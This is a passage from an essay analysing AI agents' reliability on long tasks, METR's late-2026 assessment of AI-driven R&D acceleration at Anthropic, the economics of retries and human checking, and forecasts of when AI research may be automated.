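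This is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond tests a program can score, because clients care whether a design looks right, which can't be checked automatically. It also comes close to Karnofsky's description of AI that does paid jobs, since the agent has to deliver a finished product.

A client who sent every project to Fable 5.2 would still get work worse than a professional's about 59% of the time. Some of those results might be nearly as good and acceptable at a tenth of the price, while others might be useless, but with a single pass mark they all count as failures.

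Freelance work is easier to hand over than most jobs. A client has to write a brief that a stranger can follow, so the brief includes information that a new employee would have to pick up from colleagues. The billing migration would make a poor freelance project until somebody had discovered the discounts and put them in the brief. A score of 41% on freelance projects therefore probably overstates how often the same agent could do an employee's project of the same length.

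### Work that calls for judgement

Most tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR noticed this limitation early. In its original data, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. Designing evaluations is part of the researchers' own job. They have to decide which ability matters, think of a task that would reveal it, and anticipate how a model might pass without it. A program can check whether the evaluation runs, but not whether anyone would learn much from it.

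In another task, METR compared how well models and people score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse. The task probably uses the set of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) gave to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

The result for designing evaluations is less clear. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks competent work and "useful" means good enough for METR to adopt, but they conflict if the bar also means useful. On either reading, the models have improved, and designing an evaluation that an expert would want is at best at the edge of what they can do.

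Poor judgement can spoil a long project even when every step works. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a more open-ended research task, it focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

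OpenAI's staff made similar complaints in interviews for the November report, criticising the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

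Some evidence supports that researcher's view. Anthropic has compared the next steps that models and people chose during research sessions. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing what to research, since the person has already framed the problem. But researchers make hundreds of these choices in a project.

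Reinforcement learning may explain why models' judgement lags behind their coding, because a program can score code in seconds. Nobody can score a new research direction until months later, and even then people may disagree. Mistakes in judgement therefore take longer to find. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it. If the model had chosen an unpromising line of research, the company might not have found out until the following year.

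### A gap of 30 or more

Naam compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length expected from benchmarks. Naam argues that these workplace figures discredit the best-known charts of AI progress and the forecasts that extend them.

Most of the benchmark figures in this comparison are time horizons like METR's, but converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than measured directly. The ECI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Naam makes one comparison with the horizon predicted for the company's own model and another with the 26.7 hours predicted for the best models on 1 September. A third uses *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

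| Predicted 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| For the company's own model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| In the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| For the best models on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

OpenAI's two published success rates for October support Naam's workplace estimate. The midpoints of the two groups of tasks, on a logarithmic scale, are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A METR-style curve fitted through the success rates at those lengths has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes.

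The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents got better at half-day tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length became less steep. The small change in the 80% horizon agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

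That also makes the size of the gap depend on the success rate. If the best models have a 50% horizon of a working week on METR's tasks, the gap is about 18-fold at 50%, compared with at least 33-fold at 80%. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is far outside the range of task lengths in the two groups, so a small error in either group's success rate changes it a lot. Mistakes in the estimated task lengths would shorten it further. If the classifier puts some one-hour tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group and some ten-hour tasks in the two-to-four-hour group, the groups become more alike and the curve looks flatter than it is.

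### Three replies to Naam

One of the three objections Naam records to the comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert into a time horizon. This could explain part of the largest gaps but little of the smallest. If METR's own tests put the 80% horizon of the best models at seven to ten hours, as the old ratio between its horizons would imply, then using that range instead of 26.7 hours cuts the gap with OpenAI from 133 times to between 35 and 50. The prediction for OpenAI's own model, about 6.6 hours, is already slightly below that range, so a better index would barely change the gap of 33 times.

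Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the 26.7 hours describes an Anthropic model, the company's lead could explain why the gap is 133 times for the best models but only 33 times for OpenAI's own, a factor of four. The lead can't explain any of the 33-fold gap, because that comparison uses OpenAI's model on both sides.

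Anthropic's agents might still do much better at real work than OpenAI's. gentic.news reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 points. That would be a large advantage if the tasks were as long as OpenAI's and Claude did them without help. But for its agents to have an 80% horizon 33 times as long as that of OpenAI's, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months, even if horizons double every 3.6 months. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on the freelance projects, which suggests a much smaller lead.

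The last objection could explain the most. Researchers may delegate some tasks that nobody could complete, for example because an idea doesn't work or the necessary data no longer exist. METR has people complete its test tasks first, which screens out most of the impossible ones. A company's records include them as failures, which limits the success rate of even the most capable agent. If one task in five is impossible, a flawless agent succeeds 80% of the time.

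Suppose the share of impossible tasks is the same at both lengths. Removing them from OpenAI's October figures and drawing the curve again gives these horizons:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Remaining gap, if it starts at 33 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 33 times |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 12 times |
| 40% | 7.4 hours | 2.4 hours | 4 times |
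| 50% | 8.2 hours | 4.5 hours | 2 times |

Agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so at most 54% of those tasks can have been impossible. A share near 54% is hard to believe, because agents would have had to complete almost every task that anybody could. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, so at most 21% of those can have been impossible. For research, a share of 10% or 20% seems plausible. A 10% share would shrink the gap from 33 times to about 21 times, and a 20% share would shrink it to 12 times.

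Much of the rest of the gap could come from METR and OpenAI measuring different people's time. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make the same changes. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task that counts as one hour in its records might count as five hours or more in METR's. That difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Together with a modest share of impossible tasks, it could close the gap entirely.

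That would show that METR's measurements were right, but it wouldn't make the agents any more useful to OpenAI. An employer saves the time of the person who would otherwise do the job, and that person usually knows the project. To find out how much of the gap is due to the agents, OpenAI could give its own researchers a random sample of the tasks that agents failed, and record how many they complete and how long they take.

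## Could AI be transformative without reliable long-term planning?

OpenAI's agents complete only about a third of half-day research tasks without help, yet the company's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agent time a day. AI might change society in the same way, through huge numbers of agents that often fail and people who make up for their failures. Transformative AI would then not require reliability on long plans, and anyone waiting for that reliability would notice the change too late.

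### Dividing the work into services

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes one way AI could be transformative without reliable long-term planning. In his model, "Comprehensive AI Services", many separate systems each do a limited task with a limited budget and then stop. People choose the goals and decide how to use the results. When a project needs a plan, one service can propose several and another can criticise them before a person picks one. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any single system pursuing a long-term goal.

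In the billing migration, one service could write the conversion code and another could compare the invoices. The engineer would keep track of what had happened on earlier days, so no service would need to retain that information.

The engineer's time then limits how much the company gains. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to write the brief for each piece of work and read the result. If the engineer divides the 40-hour migration into 80 half-hour pieces, handling them takes 20 hours, so the engineer can do at most twice as many migrations as before. With ten four-hour pieces, handling takes two and a half hours and the limit rises to 16 times. The greatest possible gain is the length of a piece divided by the time it takes to handle one, so task length still matters even when the work is divided.

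Fifteen minutes is also optimistic when the pieces depend on each other, because each brief has to explain the earlier decisions. Cotra guesses that dividing up a six-month project might take two months. If so, the project could be finished at most three times faster, even if AI then did every piece instantly.

Services could also divide the work and reassemble it. But if they did all of this without people, together they would be carrying out the long plan, and the company would still need to know how often the plan succeeded.

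Drexler's model is a good argument that no single agent has to be reliable over long plans, and it allows for very large changes under human direction. A 16-fold gain across most office jobs would probably count as transformative, since the world economy did not quite triple between 1760 and 1840. But that gain would require services that dependably complete four-hour pieces of work, and in October OpenAI's agents failed at most tasks of about that length unless a person intervened.

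### Three hundred tries

An agent that nearly always fails can still be useful if somebody can recognise its rare successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance per attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success.

Success takes 100 attempts on average. At $20 each, that comes to $2,000 if checking is free and $12,000 if each check takes $100 worth of a person's time. Either total is far too much for a $400 task but well worth paying for a proof of a famous theorem.

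The check also has to be very accurate. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share *f* of the failed attempts but never rejects a success. The chance that the first accepted answer is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Share of failures that the check accepts | Chance that the first accepted answer is right, if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

More attempts don't improve these odds, because they produce more failures that look like successes as well as more real successes. The check has to be more reliable when the agent is less reliable.

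Mathematicians have an almost ideal way to check proofs: Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used Lean to check a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that the theorem limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs, which almost never contain the hidden patterns that make the best-known quantum algorithms so fast. PSI's research system ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model. According to *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the system had a complete proof on the third day and then improved it twice, and every version passed Lean's check.

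People had tried to solve the conjecture too. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed it, recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he blogged in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong.

Later in November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. If a model made only one error per ten million lines and nothing caught its errors, a proof of that length would have an 18% chance of being correct. Because Lean catches errors, the model can make them far more often and still produce a correct proof.

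But these proofs took more than many short, independent attempts. A system that works on one proof for three days, or writes millions of lines that depend on each other, is carrying out a long project with a check at every step. The proofs show that a good check can make up for an unreliable agent, but they are weaker evidence that AI can do without long projects.

They have also changed mathematics much more than they have changed the rest of the world. Aaronson points out that the theorem rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most researchers didn't believe in, and that it won't change how anyone builds quantum computers. The day after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet.

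Retries could bring about another Industrial Revolution only if they worked in a field with more practical influence than mathematics. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research is such a field. AI solved a $1 million Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, even though, as Ord has observed, there is little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies want to know whether a new training method produces better models, which they can measure.

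The measurement costs money because each trial requires training a model. If each trial cost $50,000, 300 trials would cost $15 million, which a leading company would gladly pay for a major improvement. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many of the best methods emerge only when companies train much larger models. Testing one of those methods could cost as much as a finished product.

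Many research questions don't have a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two high-quality unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released better models since July. Still, the agents failed at the part of the work where no program could measure their progress.

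Most jobs, including the billing migration with its missing discounts, resemble that part. Some work doesn't allow retries even when success is easy to recognise. For example, a lawyer can't make 300 settlement offers and then withdraw the bad ones.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

AI might also greatly speed up its own development before any agent can run a long project alone. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

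Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were close to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to a METR report quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

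The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

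Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress could fit the public models alone, but doesn't fit once unreleased internal models are included.

METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. The 80% figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about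 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Readers can't check the 80% estimate because it rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague reviewed that member's work.

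Anthropic had, if anything, played down the acceleration in its public statements. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures from the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

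Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress may require a much larger change in how researchers work. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and software. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on the compute they have for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. With that compute fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.

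| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in software progress | Increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra attributes only part of the speed-up to AI, which gives an increase of four to nine times. Cotra then raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, though people can feel 12 times as fast while running many quick experiments that lead nowhere.

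These figures matter for the threshold because checking limits how much researchers gain from AI. In the $400 example, checking every result limited the gain to four times. If Anthropic's researchers really get ten times as much done, they must spend much less time checking each piece of work relative to its size, either because they seldom check closely or because they hand over very long pieces. Their agents would then be close to replacing researchers on some projects. But if the true speed-up is 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, an increase in output of about 2.6 times is enough to produce it, and ordinary assistants could provide that.

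METR's other findings suggest that AI is approaching the threshold more than bypassing it. AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs of them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They say this acceleration began before anyone had built a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They expect one to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

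Faster benchmark progress at one company is also far from a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Acceleration might still lead to such a change while agents need supervision, for example if supervised research produced a very cheap source of energy. But it also shortens the time until agents no longer need supervision. If progress doubled in speed, a threshold that was four years away would be reached in two, leaving factories, hospitals and power grids only two years to change before then.

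That could take longer if some other limit slows progress. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, namely that extra labour would achieve little without extra compute. A shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

### Leaving the hard part to people

A company can keep trying an agent on a task and hand the task to a person once that becomes cheaper. If an engineer would charge $400 for the task and a free, accurate test can check the agent's work, another $20 attempt is worth making whenever it has more than a 5% chance of success. Below 5%, it is cheaper to use the engineer.

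Under this arrangement, the amount of work left for people falls gradually as reliability rises, with no threshold at 50%, 97.8%, 99% or any other level. Suppose the company has 100 tasks, tries the agent once on each and gives the failures to an engineer. The total cost is $6,000 if the agent succeeds at 90 tasks, $4,000 at 95 and $2,400 at 99, so each extra success saves $400. A problem that comes up once in 1,000 hours of work may never be worth automating, and many of the hardest problems in long projects could be that rare.

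The earlier calculation produced a jump at 97.8% because nobody could tell which tasks had failed without paying for a check. Suppose instead that the agent flags some of its own failures, without false alarms, and that the company needs to check only the unflagged tasks. If the other costs stay the same, the company can stop checking at a lower success rate as the agent gets better at flagging.

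| Share of failures that the agent flags | Success rate at which the company can stop checking |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| 50% | 95.7% |
| 90% | 81.8% |
| 99% | 31% |

The sudden drop in human labour is also smaller if the agent flags 90% of its failures. When the company stops checking, labour per task falls from about $156 to $65, compared with a fall from $109 to nothing in the earlier case. If the agent flagged every failure, there would be no sudden drop.

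The sharpness of the threshold therefore depends on how well agents, or the tests around them, can tell good work from bad. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on general-assistant tasks, newer models' confidence was not generally a better guide to this than older models' confidence. Many companies probably still face something close to the jump, though those with good automatic tests may hardly notice one.

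Handing the work an AI can't finish to a person also works better for separate tasks than for long projects. An engineer who takes over a stuck migration on Thursday has to learn what the agent has done since Monday, which could take longer than the remaining work.

A gradual fall in cost doesn't imply a gradual rise in speed, because the work left for people limits how fast the whole project can go. Reducing the human share from 10% to 9% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to about 11, while reducing it from 2% to 1% raises it from 50 times to 100, even though both save the same amount of human labour. A company that wants to process invoices more cheaply can reasonably leave the last 1% to people, but Karnofsky's argument about automated research depends on what happens as the human share approaches zero.

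### When dependable agents are not enough

Even agents that could do every office job might change society slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, agents that made discovery instant would shorten the process by only 30%. They could also find ten times as many promising drugs, but most would have to wait if hospitals could run no more trials than before.

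Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such limits as fixed. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some testing, and how regulators might work differently. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who defend existing institutions against any change. As an example of the second, they cite the resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans".

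Better reliability has not been enough to put self-driving cars on most roads, which suggests that reliability alone may not make AI transformative. An agent that does office work could spread much faster because it needs no new vehicle, but a company still has to decide who is responsible if the agent charges 40,000 customers twice.

People disagree about sufficiency partly because they disagree about how large a change has to be. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI "transformative". But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which sets out their general view, Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology, along with electricity and the internet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place electricity at the middle level of their scale, below the Industrial Revolution. Reliable agents could therefore bring about everything Kapoor and colleagues expect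 and still not meet Karnofsky's definition.

Their argument is weakest when applied to AI companies. Anthropic's staff can use a new model before the public hears of it, and they don't need a seven-year trial before letting it run an experiment. AI research could therefore speed up for some time while hospitals and billing departments change at their usual pace.

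## When do forecasters expect the threshold to be crossed?

Forecasters mostly try to predict when AI research will be automated, because they expect that to lead to the automation of most other work. Task length was once central to their calculations. It determined the cost of training in the best-known forecasting model of 2020 and helped to set the date of a "superhuman coder" in the best-known scenario of 2025. Many forecasters now look instead at how much AI speeds up the people who build it.

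### Effective horizon length

In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when a developer could afford it. In simplified form, the estimate was

training compute = *F* × *H* × *N*,

where *F* is the computation the model uses per second of experience and *N* is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. *H* is the effective horizon length. Epoch AI defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse.

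Suppose a model needs a billion examples. If a trainer can tell within a minute whether a change has helped, the examples add up to about 8,000 working years of experience. If the trainer has to wait for a 40-hour billing migration to finish, they add up to 20 million working years, and training takes 2,400 times as much compute. Developers need an extra 3.4 years to close that gap if effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year, or an extra seven years if it grows threefold.

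Cotra did not know which horizon length was right, so the model included versions with short, medium and long horizons. Another version, based on the human genome, used examples that each lasted several years. The combined forecast had a median of around 2050.

That date now looks too late to most people in the field. One reason, according to an analysis described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, is that Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Long horizons also seem to matter less for training than the longer versions assumed. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky doubted that transformative AI would come from blind trial and error on long tasks. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first, which would attract money and produce data for further training. Agents can now complete some week-long software tasks, and developers very probably didn't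 train them on 20 million years of week-long projects, so much of what they learned on shorter tasks must have carried over.

### From time horizon to superhuman coder

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which an AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027, meaning an AI that can do the work of the company's best engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. One way of estimating the date started from METR's time horizon. The forecasters had to guess how long a horizon such an AI would need, how quickly the horizon was doubling, and whether each doubling would take less time than the one before. The scenario used 2027 because it was the most likely year. The forecasters' medians were somewhat later, since a few very late dates make the median later without changing the most likely year.

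A year later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) showed how much these guesses matter. The group had switched to a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

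The best models had an 80% horizon of about three hours that April. If a year is 2,000 working hours, the old guesses imply 11 doublings in five years, and the new ones imply 9.4 doublings in just over three years. Kokotajlo's median moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and both dates are earlier than this simple calculation implies because the group's model allows for accelerating progress. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

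*AI 2027* has held up fairly well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. Revenue has exceeded the scenario's figure of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, with Anthropic earning around $65 billion. If Naam's comparison is right, time horizons in real work are far behind the scenario.

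The group has since given time horizons less weight, because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much horizon growth will accelerate, which can lead to very different forecast dates.

### Extrapolating to a year's work

A project that takes one person a year is still a natural target. It matches Kokotajlo's requirement, and Ngo thought that a one-year AGI could do more or less everything. If the best agents had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, they need 5.6 more doublings to reach 2,000 hours, about one working year. That takes about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as recently reported, or about 40 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

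These dates are for agents that fail at half of their year-long projects. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 99% horizon is 1/69 of its 50% horizon, so reaching 99% success on year-long projects would take another 6.1 doublings of the horizon.

| Success rate on a 2,000-hour project | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
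| 80% | 7.3 | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| 97.8% | 10.6 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| 99% | 11.8 | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| 99%, if the hazard falls (Weibull, κ = 0.6) | 15.8 | mid-2031 | early 2036 |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, going from a 50% success rate to 99% takes 22 months, slightly longer than making the tasks 50 times as long. If it doubles every seven months instead, the date for 50% success comes 19 months later. Forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore disagree by years about the date because they have different success rates in mind.

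To meet the threshold, agents need only match skilled people, but nobody has good figures for how often a skilled person completes a year-long project. If skilled people succeed 80% of the time, the table gives a date between early 2029 and early 2031. An error in the starting point matters less, since even a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by only about four months at the faster rate.

OpenAI's records of real work give later and much less stable dates. If the 50% horizon implied by its success rates kept growing as it did between March and October, it would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2030. The 80% horizon for the same agents rose by only three minutes over those seven months, and if that trend continued, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 2051. The 2051 date is almost worthless as a forecast because it depends on such a small rise.

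### Why the trend might bend

The extrapolation assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Even a small departure from this greatly changes the forecast dates for high reliability.

| Time for each doubling, starting at 3.6 months | 50% success on a year's work | 99% success on a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 16 months | 26 months |
| Always the same | 20 months | 42 months |
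| 10% more than the one before | 26 months | 74 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. People who expect this kind of growth therefore worry much less about which success rate to use.

One reason to expect it is that longer tasks may require few new skills. An agent that can manage a one-month project may need to learn very little to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks required learning to plan, test and recover from mistakes. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are collections of shorter tasks, which would support this argument.

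The other reason is that AI is speeding up its own development. At twice the old pace, a threshold four years away would arrive in two. If the pace doubled again after each year's worth of progress, the first year's worth would take six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and the fourth less than one, or about 11 months in all.

Cotra calls a similar possibility the "naive extrapolation", which would produce superintelligence within a year. But as the easy ideas run out, AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at double speed, because the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

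The feedback seems to have started sooner than people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that models with six-month horizons would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies, and might arrive in early 2028. In the autumn of 2026, when the best measured horizons were around a working week, METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. AI was not the only cause, but even a smaller effect from AI at that horizon suggests that research can speed up long before agents can manage a six-month project.

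The same essay argues that growth will probably slow. Developers had recently improved their models by putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning, but they can't keep multiplying it so quickly once it accounts for a large share of their spending. Buying ever more chips also becomes harder after 2030, when continuing at the same rate would cost trillions of dollars. The essay's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of one yet. A reader of the essay had noticed that 80% horizons, which would matter more for replacing workers, seemed to have returned to a slower trend while 50% horizons grew quickly.

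Long tasks also provide little training signal. Even if an agent works ten times as fast as a person, one attempt at a year-long project takes more than eight days. People may also disagree about how to score the attempt if the project depends on judgement.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project on 10 November, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. They also give "top-expert-dominating AI" a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work, so it would cross the threshold for long plans in nearly every office job. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

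METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to predict when the AI researcher would arrive. Their estimate of AI's skill at choosing experiments gives July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated give late 2027, and the speed-ups reported by staff give mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full forecasting model that matched the current acceleration, the median was February 2027.

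Most of these methods depend on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR cautions that much of the evidence it saw there could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The February date is especially fragile because it comes from a small and unusual share of the forecasting model's runs. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November 2026 at less than 4%. The date is later if the runs must also match a more modest acceleration in May.

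*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the more basic objection that METR's study of how AI speeds up AI research provides little evidence about whether an automated AI researcher could quickly master other fields. Mastering them may require data that nobody has collected, or progress on tasks with no clear measure of success. If so, AI research could be fully automated years before law or management.

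Tadepalli also doubts that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule this out as a cause. In one model, doubling the usual amount of computing power would multiply the overall pace by 1.24 without any extra help from AI. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the same assumptions imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI's staff said they would give up 40% of headcount to use the best agents instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. GPT-5.2 is a fair baseline because it dates from about when Anthropic's acceleration began, but the estimate concerns another company, and people are not used to answering such questions.

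Other forecasters fall between these positions, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
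| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
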